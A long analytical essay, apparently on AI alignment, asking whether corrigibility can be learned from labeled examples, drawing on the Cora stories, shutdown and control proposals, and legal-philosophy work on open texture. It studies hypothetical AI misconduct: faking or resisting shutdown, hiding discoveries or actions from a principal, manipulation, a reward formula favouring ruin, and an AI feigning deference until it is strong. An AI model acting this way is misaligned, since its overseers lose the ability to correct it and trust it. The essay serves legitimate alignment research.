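| Cora | Prince tells her to draw cats, and she does. | Corrigible | His orders are part of his power to correct her, so ignoring even one would weaken him. |
| Cora | She keeps a searchable journal of her thoughts in English. | Corrigible | He can look for flaws in her thinking. |
| Cora | She puts a dictionary back where she found it. | Corrigible | Leaving it elsewhere might have costs she did not expect. |
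| Cora | She could draw more cats if she built a factory, but she doesn't build one. | Corrigible | He can always ask for a factory, but he could not easily undo one. |
| Cora | Prince gets drunk every Friday. She offers him a drug that would end the craving, but does not give it to him secretly. | Corrigible | Drugging him might move power from his hands into hers. |
| Cora | Prince orders her into a coma that she may never wake from, and she obeys without protest. | Corrigible | Any hesitation might itself come from a flaw in her. |
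| Ink | Prince tells her to throw away all the food in his pantry, and she gives the cans to a food bank. | Not corrigible | She puts her judgment in place of his. |
| Ink | She discovers a chemical weapon by accident and keeps it secret. | Not corrigible | He cannot correct a decision he does not know about. |

These stories make a better training set than the eight household cases, which fit the obedience, approval and control rules equally well. The approval rule fails here because most onlookers would applaud Ink's gift to the food bank and be horrified when Cora kills a burglar on Prince's orders. She first warns Prince and suggests disabling the man instead, but Prince insists. The obedience rule fails when Prince makes his friend Harry a second principal and Cora refuses Harry's order to stop answering to Prince.

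A learner that treated corrigibility as a list of virtues would also go wrong, because the same virtue appears in both corrigible and non-corrigible examples. Harms counts Cora's honesty as corrigible when she admits to throwing away Prince's notes, but not Ink's when Prince orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and she gives him accurate history instead. Asking about Prince's control sorts both cases correctly, which is evidence that a single principle underlies corrigibility, at least as Harms uses the word.

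The principle "keep Prince in control" does not produce all the labels by itself. When Cora considers running on less power, it gives her reasons on both sides, because more power makes her more useful to Prince and less power saves resources he may want later. She judges that a cut to 80% would have almost no downside, and checks with him. A harder case is the story in which she could drug Prince to sober him up. This would directly empower him by making him better at correcting her, and she expects that he would be glad of it afterwards. She refuses because such acts often have nasty consequences and because she might be wrong. Harms grants that an agent devoted only to empowering its principal would not be corrigible. The supposed core therefore has at least two ingredients, empowerment and a cautious view of oneself as possibly flawed, and the stories do not show how much weight each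 should get.

Harms invites readers to ask whether they could predict what Cora would do and agree with other people who understand the idea, and whether whatever produces her behavior feels simple. Agreement would be useful evidence if somebody measured it. The feeling of simplicity is much weaker evidence, because most of the stories are clear, typical cases. Cases of this kind convinced Rosch and Mervis's audiences that furniture must have a common essence.

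### A single goal or a limit on other goals?

The researcher Rubi Hudson objected in 2024 that Harms's stories explained well why each property was useful, but gave no sense that the properties were all parts of one concept. Hudson preferred to start with the most basic property, shutting down on request, then look for gaps and add other properties as needed. Harms had earlier compared this method to making an animal by building each organ separately. Each half-finished animal would be dead, Harms argued, but that would not be evidence that a complete one could not live.

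Harms conceded that an AI trained on a collection like the Cora stories would begin by memorizing particular responses, then pursue "a hodgepodge of desiderata", and that "only if you're lucky" would these merge into one goal. So even if a simple principle generated all the labels, the learner might end up with something like the five-point score. Harms also warned that, under Hudson's method, an AI that cared only about being easy to shut down might imitate any further property its trainers tried to add, such as not manipulating people, and stop once it could do so safely.

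Hudson thinks of corrigibility as a modifier that engineers can add to almost any goal. One machine might make paperclips and another diamonds, and both might let people correct them. Harms asked whether each machine would spend a spare hour making more of its product or looking for its own flaws and reporting them. If both machines always looked for flaws, they would be the same agent, and corrigibility would have replaced their goals instead of modifying them. If they went on making paperclips and diamonds, Harms would call them only semi-corrigible. Hudson would call them corrigible and treat useful self-criticism as a separate property.

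Hudson (2024), in *Simplifying Corrigibility*, goes further and keeps only one of the 2015 paper's requirements for a shutdown button, that the agent must not try to prevent its own shutdown. Hudson treats building an incorrigible successor and releasing a deadly virus as disasters of the same kind, both part of the general problem of keeping AI from doing drastic and irreversible things. A good score for outcomes could penalize such acts directly. One reader asked how this could cover manipulation, since nobody could tell from the state of the world in a hundred years whether someone had been manipulated in 2032. Hudson replied that the right tools for keeping an AI's actions low-impact and reversible do not exist yet, but would prevent manipulation in the short term if researchers could develop them.

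Hudson's later *Corrigibility Transformation* turns the modifier idea into a procedure that makes a corrigible version of nearly any goal. Roughly, the agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block an update without penalty, and receives that same reward when it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by blocking it.

A designer can also keep several properties and rank them. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate scores, ranked in this order: deference, keeping its off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and doing its task. No gain on a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. If the agent could keep its switch accessible only by lying, it would lie. A ranked list can therefore resolve conflicts that a family resemblance leaves open, provided that its designers choose the right properties and rank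 them correctly.

These views call for different labels. In one example, Prince tells an agent, Ink, to kick a puppy, and she refuses. Harms labels this not corrigible, but on Hudson's definition it has no bearing on corrigibility unless Ink would also resist being changed. Hudson's narrower label is easier to apply consistently and probably easier to learn. But a machine that learned it perfectly might still deceive people or do great damage, so its makers would have to teach it the other behaviors they want separately. Harms worries that if corrigibility has to compete with other goals, those goals will give the agent reasons to weaken it.

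Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described a related split in an online discussion, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Shah had been using "corrigibility" for both a constraint that engineers impose from outside by altering an agent's goal and a kind of agent that learns what its user wants and accepts correction. By the end, Shah thought everyone had meant the second and differed only over its purpose. Yudkowsky wanted corrigibility so that people could survive having built an AI slightly wrong, while others hoped it would help an AI find out what is good. Yudkowsky also thought Christiano used the word in about the same way. In a later exchange, however, Shah again held that Yudkowsky and Christiano meant quite different things.

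The difference in purpose matters because behavior may not reveal it. Nate Soares, who took part in the discussion, gave three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept a correction. It might be corrigible, it might be trying to do good and think its makers still know something it doesn't, or it might have some other goal and calculate that resisting would get it shut down. Someone who saw only its behavior would give it the same label in all three cases, but Soares expected only the corrigible AI to keep accepting corrections once it was old and strong.

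### Could an outsider see the pattern?

The philosopher John McDowell raised a more general doubt about learning such concepts in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), which discusses evaluative words such as "kind" and "brave". Suppose an outsider watches a community use one of these words and notes every physical and behavioral fact about each act, but doesn't try to understand why the community admires these acts. McDowell doubted that the outsider could predict how people would apply the word to new cases. Two acts that are alike in every factual respect must get the same verdict, but the acts that count as kind may share no feature that a purely factual description would reveal. Philosophers call such concepts shapeless.

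Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that a shapeless concept could not be learned. People learn words like "right" and "kind" from a limited number of examples, then mostly agree on how to apply them to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common except the word, this agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence. So learners must be picking up a pattern in the facts, even if nobody can put it into words.

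No rule about speaking or keeping silent fits these three examples from the Cora stories. Cora is corrigible when she watches a bird and does not mention her thoughts about it, because they are irrelevant and Prince is busy. She is also corrigible when she blows out a candle in an empty room and mentions it. Ink's silence about a weapon is not corrigible. The examples make sense together only to someone who understands why a person might want to stay in charge of a powerful servant that could have hidden flaws.

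The reply by Jackson and colleagues is convincing for "kind", but it is weaker for "corrigible" because it relies on people agreeing about new cases, and researchers do not yet agree about which new cases are corrigible. The argument also shows only that there is some pattern humans can pick up. That is not enough for a machine learner, because the pattern might need a very long description or be easy to find only for a learner with human concerns.

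McDowell's outsider fails, however, because he does not try to understand the community, and McDowell allowed that someone could understand its concerns without sharing them. A language model can learn from plenty of human writing why people want control over machines. Shapelessness is therefore not much of an obstacle to a model that only has to recognize corrigible behavior. A policy that acts corrigibly also needs the motivation to do so. In his discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky said that he could work out how to help fictional baby-eating aliens corrigibly, but would not want to, because he would rather they stopped eating babies.

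### Would other minds find the same concept?

Capable learners may all tend to arrive at the same concepts, an idea the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. For example, a tree contains a huge number of moving particles, but a few facts such as its species, size and position predict almost everything about it that matters from a distance. Very different minds should therefore find it useful to think in terms of trees. If the hypothesis is right, a few labels might be enough to pick out the right concept.

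One argument that corrigibility might be natural in this sense starts from subgoals. A cook who needs eggs for one course of a banquet does not wreck the kitchen to get them, because other cooks are working toward the same banquet. Anyone with a small part in a larger project, whatever it is, has reasons to keep side effects local and reversible and to stay out of the others' way. These habits look a good deal like Cora's, but the cook has them because they serve the banquet, and would have no reason to put up with a head cook who was ruining it.

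Later work gives the hypothesis some support, though none of it is about corrigibility. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues compared which inputs different neural networks represent as similar, and found that these similarities match more closely between vision and language models as the models become more capable. The match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open how much of the gap was noise. A 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, *Natural Abstractions*, concluded that the theorems proved by then did not establish the hypothesis. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith relies on the simpler idea that models trained on human writing acquire human-like concepts from it.

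Shah similarly suggested that an advanced AI would already understand the concepts people use, so training might only have to connect its behavior to the right one. This is plausible for recognizing corrigibility, and it makes the number of possible rules less worrying, because a model that already has the concept does not have to build it from the labels. But the same model also has concepts of obedience, politeness and caution, which fit many of the same examples. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole, but that training on labeled examples is very unlikely to reach it.

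### Does corrigibility depend on human values?

If corrigibility is simpler than human values, an agent should be able to have it without first working out what people really want. Armstrong (2018) argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that this is impossible beyond a few easy cases. Armstrong imagines a valet whose elderly billionaire employer wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews, but won't have time to see every album. A valet who puts the flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top is plainly manipulating the employer, and showing him a fair sample would be much better.

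But the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows he also likes flattery and would admit it with a little coaxing. It is unclear whether a corrigible valet should coax him. It is also unclear which version of him the valet should keep in control if he is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but remembers himself as better than he was. And if he asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity, almost anything the valet emphasizes will shape what he comes to value.

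An AI could learn from examples to avoid threats, lies and emotional abuse, but Armstrong thinks this would be pointless if the AI could talk anyone into anything during an hour's pleasant conversation, because no list of forbidden methods would be complete. One would instead have to judge the result by comparing what the person came to believe with what they should have believed, which requires nearly all the work of establishing the person's true values. An AI that had done this work could act on those values, so corrigibility would add little. Armstrong still considers weaker forms of corrigibility useful while people are building such an AI.

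Christiano replied that the test should be what the AI is trying to do. If he asks an AI what it wants from a conversation and it answers that it wants him to believe X, he can tell it to stop. To continue, it would have to ignore him or tell elaborate lies, and either would be a blatant failure of corrigibility. Another commenter described an honest AI that gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. It offers to explain the case for X, answers every question truthfully, and persuades its user of something false. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, and did not expect such an AI to rule out moral error.

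This answer defends much of corrigibility against Armstrong's argument, since an AI can keep its off switch working or hand over its records without a theory of the good life. It defends much less of the ban on manipulation, which appears in nearly every definition. It also makes labeling harder. In an example from another reply to Armstrong, a valet who steers the billionaire toward charities with low administrative costs is corrigible if he does so because his employer is frugal, but not if he does so because such charities are easier for him to evaluate. An AI cannot learn this difference from labeled examples that describe only the situation and the behavior.

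### The formula that rewarded ruin

An exact formula would be the best evidence that corrigibility has a simple core. The one that Harms proposed measures how much power a person has, meaning how much better things turn out by a given set of values when the person acts on those values instead of on some other set. A corrigible agent would try to make this number large. If we assume that people's actions reveal exactly which values they are acting on, and that the AI can bring about any outcome, the formula simplifies to the average of:

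v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random from a fixed range of possible human values. The AI's strategy f takes the person's real values and the values their action expresses, in that order, and gives an outcome. Both terms use v′ as the person's real values and v to score the outcome, but the person acts on v in the first term and on v′ in the second. Harms expected the best strategy to be obedience, or giving people what their actions indicate they want.

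Suppose each person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. Everyone values their favorite drink at 10 points, the other drink at 0, and a burned-down kitchen at −100. An obedient AI always serves the drink the person asks for. A ruinous AI serves that drink if the person secretly prefers the other one, and burns down the kitchen if the request is sincere.

| Scored by (v) | Real values (v′) | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
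|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Tea | Coffee | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Coffee | Tea | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Coffee | Coffee | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| **Average** | | **5** | **55** |

The ruinous AI scores eleven times as high. When the two sets of values are the same, burning the kitchen does not change its score, because the disaster appears in both terms and cancels out. When they differ, the disaster appears only in the subtracted term and raises the total. In ordinary life people mostly ask for what they want, so this AI would burn down the kitchen nearly every time. Harms had reasoned that the AI could not do much harm by the standard of v in the second term because it sees only v′ there, but it can always choose something that almost everyone would hate.

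Dropping the second term fixes the example, since obedience then averages 10 and ruin averages −45. But Harms then found that when a person's wishes are unclear, the AI does best by serving people's most common values. If most of those values favor gathering power, the AI may do so until the person clarifies what they want. Harms kept the formula only as a warning.

Corrigibility could still have a core despite this failure, just as cats exist even though no one has a formula for them. But the failure is evidence against relying on a strong intuitive grasp of the concept. Harms grasped it well enough to write dozens of stories about Cora, but still proposed a formula that rewarded an AI for ruining the world. None of the researchers who read the formula seems to have noticed the mistake, although few had checked the mathematics closely. Harms found it later while working through a toy problem.

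## Do people know the right label in situations nobody foresaw?

Harms's formula rewarded an AI for burning down kitchens, and people could easily see that this was wrong once the case came up. Other unforeseen cases are harder, because people may not know how to label them even when they know all the facts. If such a case has no correct label, an AI cannot learn the correct one from labeled examples of corrigibility.

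### Cats, gold and mothers

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described such cases in *Verifiability* (1945). Suppose you say there is a cat next door, then go and find one. Later it grows gigantic, or dies and comes back to life. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine which is right. Waismann called this feature of words open texture. More exactly, according to Shapiro and Roberts's *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

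Vagueness is a different problem, and a sharper rule can mostly fix it. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them loosely even in ordinary cases. We could make "tall" more precise, for instance, by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 meters tall. "Gold" is not vague like this, because chemists have exact tests for it. But Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold and also gives off a new sort of radiation. Chemists could then amend their definition, but they could not have done so in advance, because they had no idea what would raise the doubt.

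Open texture is also different from ignorance. A jeweler who does not know whether a ring is gold can send it to a laboratory, but in Waismann's example all the test results are already in and they don't settle the question. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The cat example does mix them. Waismann first asks whether you must pat the animal and make it purr before you can be certain it is a cat, which is a question about evidence. He then asks what to call a giant one, which is a question about meaning.

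Words often fail in new cases because they rely on assumptions that stop being true. The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example is "mother". People assumed that the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child, until medicine made it possible for them to be different women. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can respond by deciding which woman the word applies to, letting the word have more than one meaning, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother until the community has done one of these.

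Many philosophers make an exception for words that name natural kinds. They hold that "gold" has always meant whatever shares the underlying nature of our samples, so scientists can discover the right answer even in a strange case. Someone who thinks corrigibility has a simple core could likewise say that the right label in a new case is whatever the core implies, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on natural kinds, but they observe that the right way to classify things depends on the purpose. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Researchers also want corrigibility for different purposes, so they might classify the same new behavior differently even if they agreed about all the old ones.

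### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long faced this problem, because courts must apply rules to cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of debatable ones.

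Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with an example. Some patriots want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens think it an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car, but Fuller thought the rule obviously did not forbid the memorial. If the rule exists to keep visitors safe, there is no reason to apply it to a truck that never moves. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller to mean that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself.

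If Fuller is right, people who label behavior as corrigible can handle unforeseen cases by asking what corrigibility is for. This works well in some cases. Nobody needs a special rule about robots that build successors too complicated to repair, because such a successor obviously defeats the purpose of letting owners correct their robots. But purpose doesn't settle every case, because the label depends on which purposes the labeler has in mind and how much weight each one gets. The citizens who objected to Fuller's truck thought it was ugly, and their objection was reasonable if the rule was partly meant to keep the park pleasant to look at.

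There is also a case for following a rule's text even when its purpose favors a different result. Schauer has argued elsewhere that judges who do this decide faster, and may make fewer mistakes overall, because working out the best result in every case is difficult. Clear wording also lets people who disagree about values predict what will happen. Both points could apply to an AI that has to decide whether an order to shut down counts.

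### How people apply a rule

In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) tested whether people go by a rule's text or its purpose. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance after one ran around, jumped and barked. Each volunteer judged four of the eight cases below and rated from 1 to 7 how clearly the thing was a dog and how clearly it bothered other customers.

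| What the customer brings | Is it a dog? | Does it bother people? | Said it broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a pig costume | 5.8 | 4.7 | 98% |
| Misbehaved dog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 96% |
| Quiet dog | 6.1 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Guide dog | 6.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
| Stuffed dog | 5.0 | 3.1 | 44% |
| Robot dog | 2.3 | 4.6 | 27% |
| Cat | 1.7 | 3.8 | 23% |
| Goldfish | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7% |

Text and purpose both affected the answers, and text mattered more. But although the quiet dog and the guide dog got nearly the same ratings on both scales, 90% of the volunteers thought the quiet dog broke the rule and only 48% thought the guide dog did. They probably considered something that neither the rule nor its stated purpose mentions, such as a blind customer's need for the dog. A learner that knew only the text and the purpose couldn't predict this difference.

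A second study used four rules and 200 volunteers. One rule banned shoes in a house to keep the floors clean. Struchiner and colleagues estimated that people would call the rule broken 93% of the time when someone violated both its text and its purpose, and 4% of the time when someone violated neither. They estimated 62% when someone violated only the text, such as by trying on brand new shoes indoors, and 22% when someone violated only the purpose, such as by walking in with muddy bare feet.

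The last study, with 364 people, found that this preference for text depended on what else the form asked. Some participants judged only whether someone had broken the rule (or had violated its text), while others also judged whether the person was morally to blame. Participants who weren't asked about blame gave violations of text alone and of purpose alone almost the same average rating, 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale. Those who were asked about blame gave average ratings of 4.58 for text alone and 3.45 for purpose alone. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who have already given their moral opinion assume the question about the rule is about something else, namely its wording. People who label a robot's behavior might do the same if a form asks both whether the robot behaved well and whether it was corrigible.

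Giving everyone the same written definition can make labels more consistent, but it can also change them. Another eight experiments compared how people apply an ordinary concept such as "vehicle" with how they apply its dictionary definition, and found that the verdicts differed systematically. The 1,327 participants included 230 law students and 98 American judges, whose results were very similar to those of people without legal expertise. So labelers who apply a definition of "corrigible" may not pass on the intuitive concept that the examples were supposed to convey.

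### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

Engineers could avoid the word "corrigible" by asking labelers simple factual questions and computing the label from the answers. A form might ask whether the robot obeyed, whether it withheld anything and whether its owner can undo what it did. If any bad answer means the behavior is labeled not corrigible, this ought to give the same labels as asking for them directly.

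Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking people whether an item violates a code gives different labels from asking whether it has the features the code prohibits. They invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 pictures or short texts. For each item, 20 people who hadn't seen the code said whether each feature was present, and the researchers recorded a violation label for each person who found at least one. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the item violated it and then gave their reasons.

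People who reported only facts produced more violation labels than people who gave verdicts in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The verdict group also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. The two groups gave significantly different answers on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, including about 63% of the meals on which the fact group was divided.

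The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the features were for, without showing them the code. They did this to check whether the fact group had lacked context, since an outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. Whether people gave their verdict before or after reporting the features also made no significant difference.

The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items for which people had given verdicts. Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. Collecting more factual labels would therefore be a poor remedy.

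One of Harms's stories suggests how the same thing could happen with corrigibility. Cora is painting Prince's car when he tells her to go into a coma. As she starts putting her brushes away, she asks whether he wants her to stop at once or tidy up first to avoid spilling paint. A labeler asked whether she stopped immediately would have to say no, and a simple rule would then mark her as not corrigible. Harms counts her behavior as corrigible, and many people who judged the whole scene would probably agree.

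It is harder to predict whether factual questions would make labelers of corrigibility too strict overall. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people asked for a verdict give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation could harm someone. Labelers may not feel that concern for a robot, so factual labels could exceed verdicts in strictness by less, or even be more lenient. Developers who want verdicts would do better to ask for them and keep the factual answers as a record of the reasons.

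### Prince at gunpoint

The Cora stories are mostly about clear cases, but Harms also offers one without a clear answer. An intruder holds Prince at gunpoint, and Prince orders Cora to turn herself off at once without protest. If she disobeys, the intruder may shoot Prince. If she obeys, the intruder could turn her into his own servant, and she would probably be handing him Prince's power over her. Harms suggests that the corrigible action might be to shut down or to pretend to, but is not sure and does not expect everyone to agree.

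The case is hard partly because Cora cannot be sure what the intruder will do. It is still hard even when she knows that he will shoot Prince if she stays on and reprogram her if she turns off. Two of the 2015 conditions then conflict, because Cora must not resist being turned off but must also preserve her principal's ability to correct her. The purpose of keeping Prince in control does not settle what she should do, since he loses control whether she obeys or not. Pretending to shut down might save him, but the conditions were meant to prevent an agent that can fake a shutdown.

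Cora's behavior in a similar story gives some guidance. Prince has made his friend Harry a second principal, and one night while Prince is asleep, Harry orders Cora into a coma so that he can alter her mind. She shouts to wake Prince, asks Harry whether he is sure, and then obeys, although she expects Prince to lose his power over her. A learner that went by similarity might conclude that Cora should also shut down for the intruder. But the intruder, unlike Harry, is not one of her principals, and Prince has forbidden her to protest as she did with Harry. The stories don't determine how much these differences matter.

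Like the word "mother", the rule about obeying shutdown orders relies on an assumption people took for granted, in this case that obeying a principal's order keeps the principal in charge. That is ordinarily true, but when Prince gives the order at gunpoint, it serves someone else's plan.

### Which Prince?

Another of Harms's cases concerns the idea of a principal. Cora has always thought of Prince as one lasting individual. As she learns more about people, she finds it more natural to distinguish his body, his memories, his values, his legal identity and the continuity between his past and present selves. Phrases like "what Prince wants" then become ambiguous to her. AI researchers sometimes call this sort of breakdown "model splintering".

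This philosophical question may not matter in practice until the different things that identify Prince conflict. Suppose an illness destroys his memories and changes what he values, but he is still legally the same man. Before the illness he told Cora never to sell his house, and now he orders her to sell it. Obeying Prince was the right answer in all the earlier examples, but they don't show what to do when his body and legal identity favor one answer and his memories and values favor another.

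Harms does propose an answer for Cora's discovery. She should treat her new way of thinking as a sign of a possible flaw, tell Prince quickly and meanwhile keep as close as she can to the old idea of him. When Prince says the philosophy is over his head, she offers to write down her thoughts and shut down. This is sensible advice for an agent that notices the problem early, but it assumes there is still a Prince to tell. The usual advice to ask the principal when unsure helps little with the man who has a gun to his head, because he cannot answer freely, or with the ill man, because the dispute is over whether he is still the one to ask.

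### Is there a correct label before anyone decides?

Harms points out that concepts such as chairs, lakes and molecules also have unclear cases, and that this does not make the concepts complicated or controversial. That is a fair defense of the idea that corrigibility has a simple core. It is less helpful to someone who has to label the gunpoint case, because a concept can have a clear center and still imply nothing about a case at its edge. A better theory of corrigibility may one day show which action is right. Nobody has one now, and two people who share Harms's definition and agree on every fact could still label the case differently without either being mistaken.

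If no correct label exists yet, the people who label the case are making a decision rather than reporting something they know. Developers might reasonably decide that Cora should always shut down when Prince tells her to, even if someone is threatening him. An agent that has learned to ignore coerced orders must judge which orders are coerced, and a flawed agent might decide that every unwelcome order is. Other developers might reasonably want an agent to resist, because otherwise anybody with a gun can steal it. Developers could also choose a policy that one reader of Harms's stories suggested, which might work well. Cora would announce beforehand that she will never shut down under such a threat, giving intruders less reason to make one.

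So a case can have a label in the training data even if it had no correct label beforehand. If labelers split evenly over whether Cora should obey or resist, the majority label will depend on who happened to answer that day. The classifier will then learn that label the same way it learns that hiding an off switch is not corrigible. Developers could keep the percentages instead of the majority verdict, or make the decision themselves and record that they did. Either would let them see later which labels reflected a shared understanding and which reflected a choice.

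Even if developers leave the case out of the training data, the agent must still shut down or stay on when the case arises, and its choice will depend on whatever rule its inductive bias favored. The developers would also find it hard to tell whether it had generalized correctly, since they would have no answer of their own to compare with its choice.

Developers also cannot cover every situation by settling hard cases one at a time. A decision about guns leaves open what to do about blackmail, a forged court order or a principal under hypnosis. Waismann thought that every description has a "horizon of open possibilities," however much detail people add.

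### Wei Dai's dilemma

Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, asks whether labelers can pass on even their understanding of ordinary cases. The essay responds to Christiano's plan, in which a person called the overseer answers questions and a model learns to imitate the answers. The overseer then uses many copies of the model to answer harder questions, a new model learns to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats. A strange or manipulative question might mislead the overseer, so Christiano proposed splitting tasks into pieces small enough to be safe.

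Wei Dai compares corrigibility to translation. A good translator knows far more than she can explain, and most of that knowledge would be useless if she saw only one word at a time instead of a whole sentence in context. Wei Dai thinks being corrigible similarly involves building a picture of the user from everything one knows about them and about people in general, working out what a request means, and balancing the request against the user's values while, most importantly, keeping the user in control. People can't explain how they do much of this.

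If overseers see only small questions, they cannot use their tacit sense of corrigibility, and a system trained on their answers will be too literal and lack common sense. They can use it on large questions, but something in the material might corrupt their judgment, and the system would then learn the corrupted version. Letting the AI learn from books, recordings or other people has the same problem, because it must still put small or large questions to the people it learns from. Wei Dai concludes that corrigibility cannot be learned safely, at least not in any way that was clear at the time.

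Christiano's main reply was that corrigibility does not require this much. Wei Dai had described an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank without leaving a trace, because it does not know its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it cut back the usual ways of asking for feedback. Christiano thought these failures were much easier to avoid, because an AI has to take specific actions to commit them. On this view, an AI needs to help as well as it can, and its understanding of people can improve later.

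Wei Dai then accepted that the essay was based on a misunderstanding of what Christiano meant by corrigibility, although Christiano's published list included helping users to make better decisions and clarify their preferences. Christiano called the essay a reasonable response to that list, and "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to the plan. Christiano's reply weakens the dilemma, since people need less tacit knowledge to recognize that an AI is hiding something from its user than to understand everything the user would want. But it does so by narrowing the meaning of corrigibility, so an AI could be corrigible in Christiano's sense and still do great harm by mistake.

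Christiano also defended small questions. To find the meaning of a sentence, one overseer could divide it into two phrases, others could list the possible meanings of each phrase, and others could judge which combinations were plausible. Wei Dai offered a test sentence saying that "some of the undisciplined children in his class" couldn't keep still for long. It could mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the restless children in the class were the undisciplined ones. Christiano's sketch produced one reading, and he thought finding the other would take a much deeper search, possibly through a very large database. A fluent reader can notice both in a few seconds, so the example supports Wei Dai's claim that small questions lose something, even if enough of them could eventually recover it.

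A small question can also leave out what matters to the user. Christiano gave the example of an AI that asks itself for the fastest way to make somebody toast. The fastest way might involve preventing anyone from interrupting, and a person who saw only the question about speed would have no reason to object. Christiano would have the AI ask for the fastest way to make toast corrigibly, or ask for each method's drawbacks as well. But Christiano admitted not knowing exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible, and having no simple definition of the word. This is roughly what Wei Dai's account of tacit knowledge would predict.

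Another participant in the discussion doubted that corrections would carry over to new cases. Suppose a socially awkward man brings slips of paper with clever replies to a date and reads from them when he is stuck. A friend can easily persuade him to leave the slips at home, but it is much harder to explain what was wrong with them in a way that prevents similar mistakes. Christiano agreed that AI systems would probably generalize differently from people, and thought that AI alignment should not depend on detailed claims about how a system will behave on a new distribution. He hoped only that a system could avoid deliberately incorrigible acts there.

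Someone who labels whole situations faces a similar dilemma. A short description may leave out what the labeler's judgment depends on, such as the user's tone of voice or what she said the day before. A long one includes more of this, but if an AI wrote it or it describes plans too complicated for the labeler to follow, the labeler may approve of something because the description was persuasive. Modern language models have lessened the problem of missing context, since they learn from whole documents in which people use their tacit knowledge. The problem of persuasion remains, because people still have to judge whether a model trained this way has learned the notion of corrigibility they meant.

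### Do labelers agree?

No published study appears to have measured how well people agree on which behavior is corrigible. Harms expects intelligent people to agree about simple cases and to disagree somewhat about cases like the one at gunpoint. Researchers could test both predictions by removing the labels from the Cora stories and asking a few dozen people to supply them.

Such a study would be most useful if it distinguished between the reasons people disagree. If they are unsure what happened, more facts should reduce the disagreement. If they are using different concepts, a shared definition should help, although it may also move them away from their own intuitions. Disagreement that remains after both steps would suggest open texture, or at least a difference over purposes that the definition did not settle. The researchers could also vary the other questions on the form to see whether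 the labels shift as they did in the experiments on rules.

People might give steadier answers if they were asked to compare two behaviors instead of labeling one. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* uses this method to study the rule "no vehicles in the park". Some participants choose which of two things is the better example of a vehicle, and others choose which is the worse violation of the rule. With robots, one group could choose which of two behaviors is more corrigible, and another could choose which is better overall. If the two rankings matched, the first group might be rating good conduct in general rather than corrigibility.

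The choice of cases would matter as much as the wording. People would probably label each of the eight household cases the same way whichever rule they had in mind, so a study would be more informative if it used cases where the rules lead to different labels, such as the guest's order to lock out the owner.

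## Does deference conflict with the way capable minds work?

Yudkowsky would not expect an AI trained on labeled examples to become corrigible, even if people agreed on every label. He thinks almost any way of thinking well leads a mind away from deference, so an AI that gets better at thinking will tend to lose whatever deference its makers taught it.

He made this argument in 2018, in reply to Christiano's plan to have groups of corrigible assistants help people train stronger ones. It has three steps:

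1. Corrigibility probably has a simple core, meaning that a full description of it would be shorter than a full description of human values.
2. Deference is anti-natural, Yudkowsky's term for a pattern of thought that runs against what general reasoning ability tends to produce.
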